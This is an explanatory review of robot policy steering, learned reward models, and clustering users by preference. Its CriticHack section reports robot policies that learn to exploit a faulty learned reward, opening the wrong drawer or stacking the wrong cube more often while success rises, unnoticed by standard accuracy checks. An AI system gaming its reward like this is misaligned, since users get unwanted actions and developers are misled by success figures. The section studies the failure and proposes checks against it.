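| VLM judging from motor commands | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| VLM judging latent states, no sentences | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Success classifier on latent states | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On average, FOREWARN raised success from 0.20 to 0.73 with the original requests and from 0.40 to 0.70 with the new ones. The paper claims an improvement of over 30%, which fits the smaller gain. It also claims an advantage of about 40% over VLMs that must predict and judge at once, which corresponds to leads of 47 and 37 percentage points over the VLM that worked from motor commands. Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per score, but their error margins fit 10. Even with 10 trials, an average gain of 30 points over three tasks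 is unlikely to be chance, though differences on a single task are weak evidence.

The classifier matched FOREWARN on the original requests while using fewer resources. But it had learned to treat grasping the handle as success, so it still chose the handle when it was oily, and failed every time. FOREWARN describes in sentences what the robot will do and judges separately whether the user wants that, so only the judgment has to change with the request. For a household, this is an advantage over a reward model trained on one person's rankings, which would need retraining whenever her reasons changed.

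With the original requests, FOREWARN did about as well as the RAPL policy or better, and the user supplied one sentence instead of 20 rankings. However, this moved work from the user to the developer, who had to record and describe 250 runs for each task. The descriptions also limit what the VLM can consider. If none of them covered how gently the robot let go of the fork, the VLM would have no basis for choosing a plan when a user asked for gentleness.

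Wu and colleagues blame the remaining failures mainly on the world model, whose predictions were right for 80% of cup plans and 75% of bag plans. But in their own breakdown, the descriptions were wrong about as often, with 90% correct for the cup and 70% for the bag.

Each choice takes 3.7 seconds, nearly all of which the VLM spends writing and comparing the sentences. The fork task needs two choices, one before picking up the fork and one before placing it. The delay is tolerable before the robot lifts a cup, but too long for it to react if a child reaches for the cup midway. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) avoids the delay by using its VLM only once, at the start, to draw the path the robot should follow. A simple geometric check then compares five candidate movements with that path in under a millisecond, and the arm keeps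 running at 15 steps a second. A drawn path can show where the gripper should go, but probably not how hard it should squeeze.

### Pointing, sketching and nudging

A person can also judge the plans. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a project of MIT and NVIDIA, lets users click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path, or push the arm by hand. For a click or a sketch, the method measures the average distance between the planned movement and what the user indicated. The simplest way to use this distance is to draw a batch of plans and pick the closest one, as FOREWARN does with sentences. Another is to adjust the plan during denoising to reduce the distance, so that the policy produces movements it would rarely or never have proposed alone.

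In one simulation, users sketched which of several blocks a robot should pick up next. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Method | Intended block | Valid movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the closest plan | 33 | 100 | 33 |
| Pull towards the sketch at every step | 86 | 15 | 15 |
| Pull in the early steps only | 83 | 84 | 67 |

Picking the closest plan never made the robot's movements worse, but in two thirds of the trials the robot went for the wrong block because the batch had no plan for the right one. The strong pull nearly always sent the arm to the right block but then usually made it fumble. Pulling only in the early steps, when the movement takes its rough shape, let the policy fill in the details as it had learned to.

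Wang and colleagues trace the fumbling to the way the pull combines with the policy. Adding the two at each step roughly amounts to adding two scores, one for how plausible a movement is under the policy and one for how well it fits the sketch. Suppose a path through a wall scores 0 for plausibility and 0.9 for fit, while a path round the wall scores 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 0.9 and 0.8, so the impossible path ranks higher. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0 and 0.15, which puts the path round the wall first. Their method, stochastic sampling, repeats the denoising several times at each noise level, which brings the result closer to the product. In a simulated maze, where some of the sketches ran through walls, it kept collisions at 1%, the same as without steering, while the simple pull raised them to 6%. Stochastic sampling also followed the sketches more closely.

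Most people would probably try pushing the arm by hand first, but this worked badly. In a toy kitchen with a real arm, a push often left the gripper in a position the policy had not encountered in training, and the robot then failed the task. Clicking on the desired object, combined with stochastic sampling, raised by 21% the share of runs that both succeeded and matched the user's intent, but the robot still failed more often than it did without steering.

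### Beyond the robot's own proposals

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* objects that nearly all such methods stay within the movements the policy already produces, and argues that genuine steering must go beyond them. The objection clearly applies to FOREWARN, whose new requests only reversed the user's choice between behaviors already in the demonstrations. It would not have helped a user who wanted the cup carried on a saucer, for example.

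Several methods partly address this limitation by changing the proposed plans instead of only ranking them. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an evolutionary procedure that repeatedly refines the plans towards a goal that a large model has inferred from the task. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, search over the random noise from which a policy starts. This search can find rare plans that a few random draws would miss, and it satisfied constraints such as avoiding collisions more often than picking the best of several draws did. However, it can only find plans that the policy could produce from some noise. For VLAs that output their actions as tokens, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts tokens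 derived from the user's input, and the policy generates the rest.

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, take the first draft of the movement out of the policy's hands altogether. The user draws a line on the camera image, marks a point or gives a rough direction. A separate small VLA, trained on 500 recordings of the same type of arm moving about without a particular task, turns this input into a complete draft a. The system then mixes the draft with random noise ε,

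z = (1 − γ) a + γ ε,

and the robot's own policy removes the noise. With γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and with γ = 1 it ignores the user. RoboPrompt starts with a low γ and raises it each time the robot replans, so the user's line governs the first movement and the policy's skill gradually takes over. (The full version derives part of the noise from the draft itself, which makes the transition smoother.)

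In the main test, an arm had to put bread into a pot or one of two toaster slots. Its policies had learned all three placements from demonstrations with the same instruction. The arm moved as the user had indicated after 97% to 100% of interventions, depending on the policy. Getting the bread to its place was harder, but average progress through the task rose from 60% to 80% with π0.5, from 47% to 65% with a diffusion policy, and from 46% to 57% with a third policy, FastWAM. Users had to intervene between two and five times per attempt, which is a lot of supervision for such a simple task.

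That burden shrank once the researchers trained the policies on the steered runs, as in DAgger. On a version of the task with a single slot, the average number of interventions per attempt fell from 2.60 to 0.47 within two or three rounds. After a five-minute introduction, six volunteers who had never used the system got about as far with the bread as experienced users, although they intervened more often. This makes RoboPrompt easier for ordinary users than the remote control that RECAP's corrections depend on. But a line on a picture shows only where the gripper should go, so users have no obvious way to ask for gentleness. Zou and colleagues also note that the system can't yet control hands with several fingers.

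### When no plan fits, or several do

FOREWARN always picks one of its six candidates, even when all of them would crush the chips or when the request is ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there are two bins. VLMs tend to be overconfident in both situations. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends FOREWARN with uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which gives the VLM a "none of the above" option and uses the VLM's uncertainty to decide whether the robot should act.

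First, they change how the VLM arrives at its probabilities. If every plan puts the cup in the clean bin, a VLM asked to choose directly will give that outcome nearly all the probability. UPS has the VLM first list what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning θ, and then judge the plans separately under each one:

P(option) = Σ P(option | θ) P(θ | request).

Suppose the VLM gives a 60% chance that the user meant the clean bin and a 40% chance that she meant the dirty one. No plan matches the second meaning, so "none of the above" gets 40%.

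These probabilities may still be very inaccurate, so UPS corrects them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collected 80 practice cases, half with ambiguous requests, and marked every acceptable option in each. A case's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the VLM gave any acceptable option at any stage of the task. For a target of 85%, the cut-off q is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores, because 81 × 0.85 rounds up to 69. In a new case, UPS keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

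If the new case comes from the same source as the practice cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 69 is therefore 69/81, just over 85%, and when it is, the set contains all the acceptable options.

With q = 0.7, for instance, an option needs a probability of 0.3. If the VLM gives 0.55 to the clean bin, 0.40 to the dirty bin and 0.05 to "none of the above", both bins stay in the set. The robot then acts on a fixed rule:

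- If the set contains a single plan, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question and adds her answer to the request.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over by remote control. Those corrections later train a small extra network that adjusts the policy's movements.

A robot can easily satisfy this kind of guarantee by keeping every option and asking about everything. When the researchers had the VLM reason step by step instead of listing possible meanings, the robot asked questions in nearly 100% of cases in some tests. Listing the meanings separately lets UPS reach the target with fewer questions.

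These are the success rates, in per cent, for a real arm sorting a cup into one of the two bins, over 20 trials with clear requests and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| Method | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without steering | 35 | 35 |
| FOREWARN, without calibration | 80 | 50 |
| UPS with questions | 85 | 65 |
| UPS with questions and retraining | 90 | 80 |

The 30% improvement that Yuan and colleagues report for ambiguous requests includes the effect of retraining. Questions alone added 15 percentage points, or three trials out of 20, which could be luck. The number of trials in which the robot went ahead with a plan that failed is a better measure of the questions' effect. With ambiguous requests, it fell from eight to two, because the robot asked for help in several of the trials it couldn't complete. After retraining, the robot no longer asked for such help, and the number of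 failed plans rose to four.

UPS also needed less physical help than other ways of collecting corrections. A person controlled the cup-sorting robot for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when the person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered a request for help. This measure favours UPS somewhat, because a question to the user counts as one time step no matter how long she takes to answer.

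The 85% applies only under conditions that would be hard to meet in a home. The test requests came from the same list as the practice requests, whereas a family would use its own phrases. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct, but in the FOREWARN tests they were often wrong. If the world model wrongly predicts a clean grasp, the VLM can be confident and well calibrated but still wrong about what the arm will do. Retraining the policy changes the plans it proposes, so somebody has to repeat the calibration each time.

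Finally, the robot can ask only about differences that appear in the descriptions. Before the VLM chooses, UPS randomly keeps one plan from each group whose descriptions mean the same thing. If the descriptions mention the bin but not the grip, a plan that holds the cup by the rim and one that holds it by the handle become a single option. The robot would ask the woman who drinks from the rim which bin she meant, but it would choose the grasp at random.

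## When the learned reward is wrong: the CriticHack experiments

A robot that picks the wrong plan at run time gives the user one bad grasp, but a policy trained on a reward that makes the same mistake learns to repeat that grasp. Developers increasingly get the training reward from a general robot reward model, which takes a video of a rollout and a language instruction and scores how well the robot followed the instruction. Such a model could replace the people who labelled every practice attempt for π*0.6, and it doesn't need retraining for each task.

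### Reward models for any task

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two vision-language models, with four and eight billion parameters, to grade the end of a rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, which can't teach a model what failure looks like, so the researchers made examples of failure and partial success from them by cutting some videos short and pairing others with an instruction the robot had not followed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success when paired with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a failure when paired with an instruction to clean the pot. Together with robot trials that people had graded, this produced 45,072 training examples.

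The larger model then supplied the reward for training a diffusion policy on a real arm. The table gives percentage success rates, each from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also compared reward models of varying accuracy. The more accurately a model graded recordings it hadn't seen, the better the policy trained on it performed (correlation 0.83). They conclude that accuracy on recorded attempts effectively predicts how useful a reward will be in training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. They point out that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and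 that an accurate measure of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to measure, because the robot may get halfway and then drop the object, but it is easy to tell that a success was better. Robometer therefore learns to predict progress from successful demonstrations, and to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure at the same task. Others contrast a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. The model also estimates the probability that the task is complete at each frame.

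Liang and colleagues measured how well each version ranked failed, middling and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A version that learned only from progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success at one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward reached 55%. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, and training then reinforced the mistake. With Robometer, the policy learned to avoid such errors. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (*Large Reward Models*, 2026) have since trained similar models that score single images and used them to improve policies in simulation and on real robots.

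### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer has the same weakness in other scenes. They instructed a simulated robot to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress with anything.

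The main experiment started from a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and failed in some other way in 68.7%. The researchers then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updating all 252 million weights of the denoising network. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight images and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success in the last image was the reward.

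For the control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way but took the reward from the simulator, which measures exactly how far the middle drawer is open, so any difference between the two must come from the reward. They trained five policies with each reward, each with its own random seed, and tested every policy on the same 512 test seeds. They also trained three policies with RoboReward and three with the full recipe that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer. The table shows changes in percentage points.

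| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, full recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success rose with every reward. Wrong-object failures also rose with each learned reward, but stayed about the same with the control reward. They increased by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. The pattern held after three more runs with each reward. All eight Robometer runs added more wrong-object failures than any of the eight control runs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

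The full recipe uses more of Robometer's output. It penalizes the robot for every time step and ends the attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also crossed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Under this recipe, the robot can therefore reduce its total time penalty by pulling the wrong drawer.

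A second starting policy, which had already been trained against both learned rewards, showed a smaller effect on a different cabinet layout. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while the control lowered both slightly. Each test used the same seeds before and after training, so Luo and colleagues could see where the new failures came from. Across the five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

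The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm facing a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the figures are percentages.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0 | 10.0 |

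After training with Robometer, the real robot opened the wrong drawer 29 times and the right one 21 times. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so we can be fairly confident of its direction but not its size. The rise in success on the real robot could be due to chance.

The starting policy was poor, and a partly open drawer is easy to pull further, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a competent household robot would make this mistake. But they show that training can make the mistake more common while the success rate improves.

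### Why the usual checks pass

Before training, a developer would normally check that the reward model scores successes higher than failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that guesses. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks respectable. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

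The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average, and wrong-object failures have little weight in it. They made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. Against the other 352, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. So

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been zero and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Over all the attempts Luo and colleagues collected in that experiment, wrong-object failures tended to score higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

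To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, the researchers rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with other instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero, as they should. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60, even though the top drawer was now the correct one. RoboReward made the same error by a smaller margin. Both models evidently distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another.

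The training data may explain this. Robometer learned to reject the wrong task from pairs of videos drawn from the whole dataset, so the two would usually have shown different scenes and actions. A model can tell such videos apart without identifying which of three similar drawers an instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot does the right thing to another object in the same scene.

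Developers also check whether the robot succeeds more often after training. Success rose under this faulty reward, so that check would have missed it, though it would have caught the faulty rewards of Tien and colleagues, under which most policies failed. Somebody had to look at what the robot was doing to find the fault, as with the apparent grasp of 2017.

### When a failure grows

Success and a particular failure can rise together because of the formula DPO starts from, which multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Adding up the new probabilities of all rollouts with the same outcome gives that outcome's new share.

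The example below uses the real starting shares with invented scores and β = 0.5. For simplicity, every attempt with the same outcome has the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 28% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 21% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 51% |

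Success gets the highest reward, yet the wrong drawer gains seven points. Its score of 0.55 is below that of success but far above the average of 0.32, and most of the attempts it can replace score only 0.20. Luo and colleagues state the general rule that, under light training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than that of the rollouts it competes with, regardless of whether it scores higher than success.

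Raising the wrong drawer's score to 0.65, above the score for success, changes little at this stage. Success still rises to 27%, and the wrong drawer reaches 24%. The ranking determines the most common outcome only when training optimizes the score much more strongly. With β = 0.02, the wrong drawer would account for 91% of attempts and success would fall to 9%.

The experiments also produced this second pattern, the familiar form of reward over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while performance on the real goal gets worse. In one variant, the researchers left the policy's weights unchanged and trained only a selector that chose the policy's starting noise from 24 fixed sequences. In one run of this variant, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would notice that change, but the milder pattern is easier to miss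 because a higher success rate looks like a reason to continue.

Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to the 512 actual attempts, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The actual increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula correctly predicts that both rise but underestimates the increase in wrong-object failures, perhaps because it can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also produce new ones.

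Not every learned reward has this effect, either. In the experiments with fixed noise sequences, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, which covered two tasks and two reward models. A useful rule must therefore identify both the safe and the dangerous cases.

### Predicting the failure before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts and their scores, so the researchers could make predictions before training and then test them on a new task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. When the two cubes swapped places, the policy largely switched to the other cube.

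A wrong stack therefore competed mainly with a right one, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. When a nearly red decoy lay in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and right ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would increase. With the cubes swapped, right stacks had the advantage. The rule also predicted no increase in wrong stacks in a third arrangement, where the red cube lay in the lower-scoring position but the policy trained with both the nearly red decoy and a blue one.

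All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%. A developer who tested only the swapped arrangement would have seen excellent results and missed that the same reward, with two cubes exchanged, trained the robot to stack the wrong cube most of the time.

The blue decoy helps reconcile these results with those of Liang and colleagues, whose robot learned to leave the wrong object alone. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube an average of only 0.12 to 0.17. It apparently distinguishes objects that look clearly different but has trouble when they differ only in position or slightly in colour. Kitchens have plenty of both clearly different and similar objects, and a user's own mug may stand next to five identical ones.

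Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The table shows the check for six of the experiments. The score to beat is the average over all attempts in the drawer experiments and the average over right stacks in the cube experiments.

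| Experiment | Average score of wrong-object failures | Score to beat | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's full recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Cubes, decoy in the favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
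| Cubes, swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The check was right in all nine experiments where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos. On videos of the real arm before training, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

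The check's weak point is its fourth step, which requires somebody to know which attempts compete. With the swapped cubes, wrong stacks scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 over all attempts, so the comparison used for the drawers would have rejected a reward that turned out to work well. The researchers avoided this because they had studied how the policy chose a cube. The check also covers only failures that somebody has thought to label.

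### Putting the other drawers back

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem once the check rejects a reward, because wrong-object failures grew steadily from the first rounds. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made matters worse because the difference was usually larger for attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

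Their repair changes the images instead of the model. After each simulated attempt, the computer redraws the eight images that Robometer will judge, with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original position. The robot and the middle drawer stay as they were at that moment. If the robot has pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same place but the upper drawer where it started, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The average score of wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, while successful attempts kept nearly all of their score.

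Training on the new scores raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on the new scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. The two kinds of policy succeeded about equally often.

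Redrawing the pictures without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects that the instruction leaves out. That list is easy to write for "open the middle drawer", but much harder for "tidy the table" or for a request that relies on the robot's knowledge of the user, such as fetching a snack for somebody who likes dairy products. Some tasks also require the robot to move an object nobody mentioned, such as a jug in front of the bowl it has to fetch. Putting the jug back would then produce an image of a scene that never occurred.

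The reset would also hide side effects. If a robot knocked over a vase while opening the right drawer, the new pictures would show the vase standing. The repaired reward neither rewards nor penalises the robot for disturbing other objects. This did no visible harm in the drawer experiment, where the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, rose no more than under the control. A user who cares about her belongings would still want a reward that accounts for such damage.

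Luo and colleagues tested only wrong objects, so we can only infer what their results mean for preferences about how a robot does a task. Suppose a policy picks up a cup by the handle in 20% of attempts and by the rim in 30%, and drops it in the other 50%. A reward model that scores only whether the cup was lifted might give both grasps 0.6 and a dropped cup 0.2. With β = 0.5, training would raise handle grasps to 28% and rim grasps to 41%. The success rate would rise from 50% to 69%, but the robot would also touch the rim the woman drinks from more often than before.

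The check should also work here, since it needs only labels and scores. She, or somebody who knew what she wanted, could mark the rim grasps in a hundred or so videos, and a high average score for those grasps would be the warning sign. The repair would not work, because the robot has picked up the right cup and there is no wrong object to put back. Adding "by the handle" to the instruction might help, but if a model's scores hardly depend on which drawer the instruction names, they may not depend on which part of a cup it names either. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness, so its scores could fail to reflect a preference for gentleness however clearly the instruction stated it.

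The remaining option is to use labels to change the reward. In another control, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures, and used its output as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. For a preference about the cup, a person would have to provide the labels, and the classifier would work only for that task and for people who shared their preference.

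## Serving many users who disagree: preference-based reward clustering

A company that sells robots to thousands of homes can't assume its customers all have the same preferences. It could train one policy on all users' labels or a separate policy on each user's labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), which sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group.

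### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

Suppose 70% of users want a robot to hold their cup by the handle, and 30% want it to leave the handle free for them. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their answers gives the handle grasp a 70% chance of winning a comparison, so its reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other grasp's. If the reference policy uses both grasps equally often, and training multiplies each grasp's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β = 0.2, the new policy takes the handle 99% of the time, even though only 70% of users prefer that. The model treats disagreement between users the same way as indecision in a single user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same bias towards majority preferences in standard preference training.

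Training a separate policy for each user avoids this problem but leaves each policy far fewer labels to learn from. In the experiments in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), each user's preferences came from a combination of 13 features. Many combinations could fit a handful of answers, so predictions were worst with ten answers from a user and improved steadily as the number of answers rose to 90.

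Separate policies for each user are also hard to validate. Kim and colleagues cite powered leg exoskeletons, which American regulators class as medical devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could do all this for five policies but could hardly do it for one per customer.

### Three ways to add up satisfaction

To compare these options, the company has to combine many users' satisfaction into one number. Suppose three users rate two policies from 0 to 1.

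| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Policy A has higher utilitarian welfare, which is the average satisfaction across users. Policy B has higher egalitarian welfare, which is the satisfaction of the worst-off users, and higher Nash welfare, the geometric mean, which rises with each user's satisfaction but falls sharply when anybody gets very little. If the third user's rating of policy A were 0.3 instead of 0.1, policy A's Nash welfare would be 0.62, and policy B would do better only by egalitarian welfare.

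The ratings show how satisfied each person is, and more labels would make the table more accurate, but neither can settle which measure the company should use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this choice to an older dispute between utilitarian aggregation, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, and protection of minorities from harm, associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

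The average also assumes that one person's 0.9 means as much as another's. Tripling the third user's numbers would give policy B the higher average. It would not change the order under the geometric mean, because it would triple the product for both policies.

Users may also exaggerate. If the third user knew the company was maximising the average, she could report 0 for policy A and 0.8 for policy B, and policy B would win. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists such strategic reporting as a central difficulty and notes that the results of welfare-based methods depend strongly on the measure chosen.

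A view of fairness can even determine whose preferences a company learns about. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider AI simulators that label comparisons on people's behalf but are more accurate for some people than for others. Their method can put only a limited number of questions to humans, so it directs them to wherever the answers should most raise a chosen welfare measure.

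### How PREC forms its groups

Each PREC user watches a set of short clips and labels each one good or bad. The developer decides how many groups there will be. Training then has five steps:

1. A computer pools everybody's clips and trains an encoder to predict how the robot's state will change, given its present state and action. This step uses no labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. The encoder stays fixed from then on.
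2. Each group gets its own small reward network, which turns the encoder's output into a reward. If R is the average reward over a clip, the model gives the clip a probability of σ(R) of being labelled good.
3. The computer assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains her labels.
4. It retrains each group's reward on the labels of its members. Everyone else's labels count too, but with only 5% of the weight, which keeps a group with two or three members from fitting their mistakes.
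5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, reinforcement learning on recorded data produces one policy per group.

In the third step, the computer multiplies the probabilities that each group's reward gives to the user's labels. Suppose she has labelled three clips. The first group's reward gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, whose product is 0.504, and the second group's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, whose product is 0.072. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she belongs to the first is 0.504/(0.504 + 0.072), or 87.5%.

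In steps 3 and 4, the quality of the groups and the quality of the rewards depend on each other. Kim and colleagues prove that, if each step works as intended, alternating between the two steps never decreases a lower bound on the probability of all the labels. The bound therefore converges, though the resulting grouping may not be the best one.

PREC looks for groups that explain the labels well, without using any of the three welfare measures, which the researchers calculate afterwards. With three groups available, splitting a large group in two might explain more labels than giving two unusual users their own group, even if those two were the least satisfied.

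### Thirty simulated users

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four standard simulated robots that learn to move: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. A program simulated 30 users who each weighted three qualities differently. For Hopper and Walker2d, the qualities were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. For HalfCheetah and Ant, they were stable posture, keeping direction and keeping to a target speed. A user labelled a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Each user labelled 50 clips of Hopper or Walker2d, or 100 of HalfCheetah or Ant. In further tests, the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human lapses, such as pressing the wrong key or judging a clip mainly by its ending.

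PREC grouped like-minded users better than the alternatives did, especially when there were many groups. The silhouette score measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other one, with a maximum of 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54. Training a separate model for each user and then grouping similar models scored 0.12, and even a method that was given the three qualities in advance scored 0.27.

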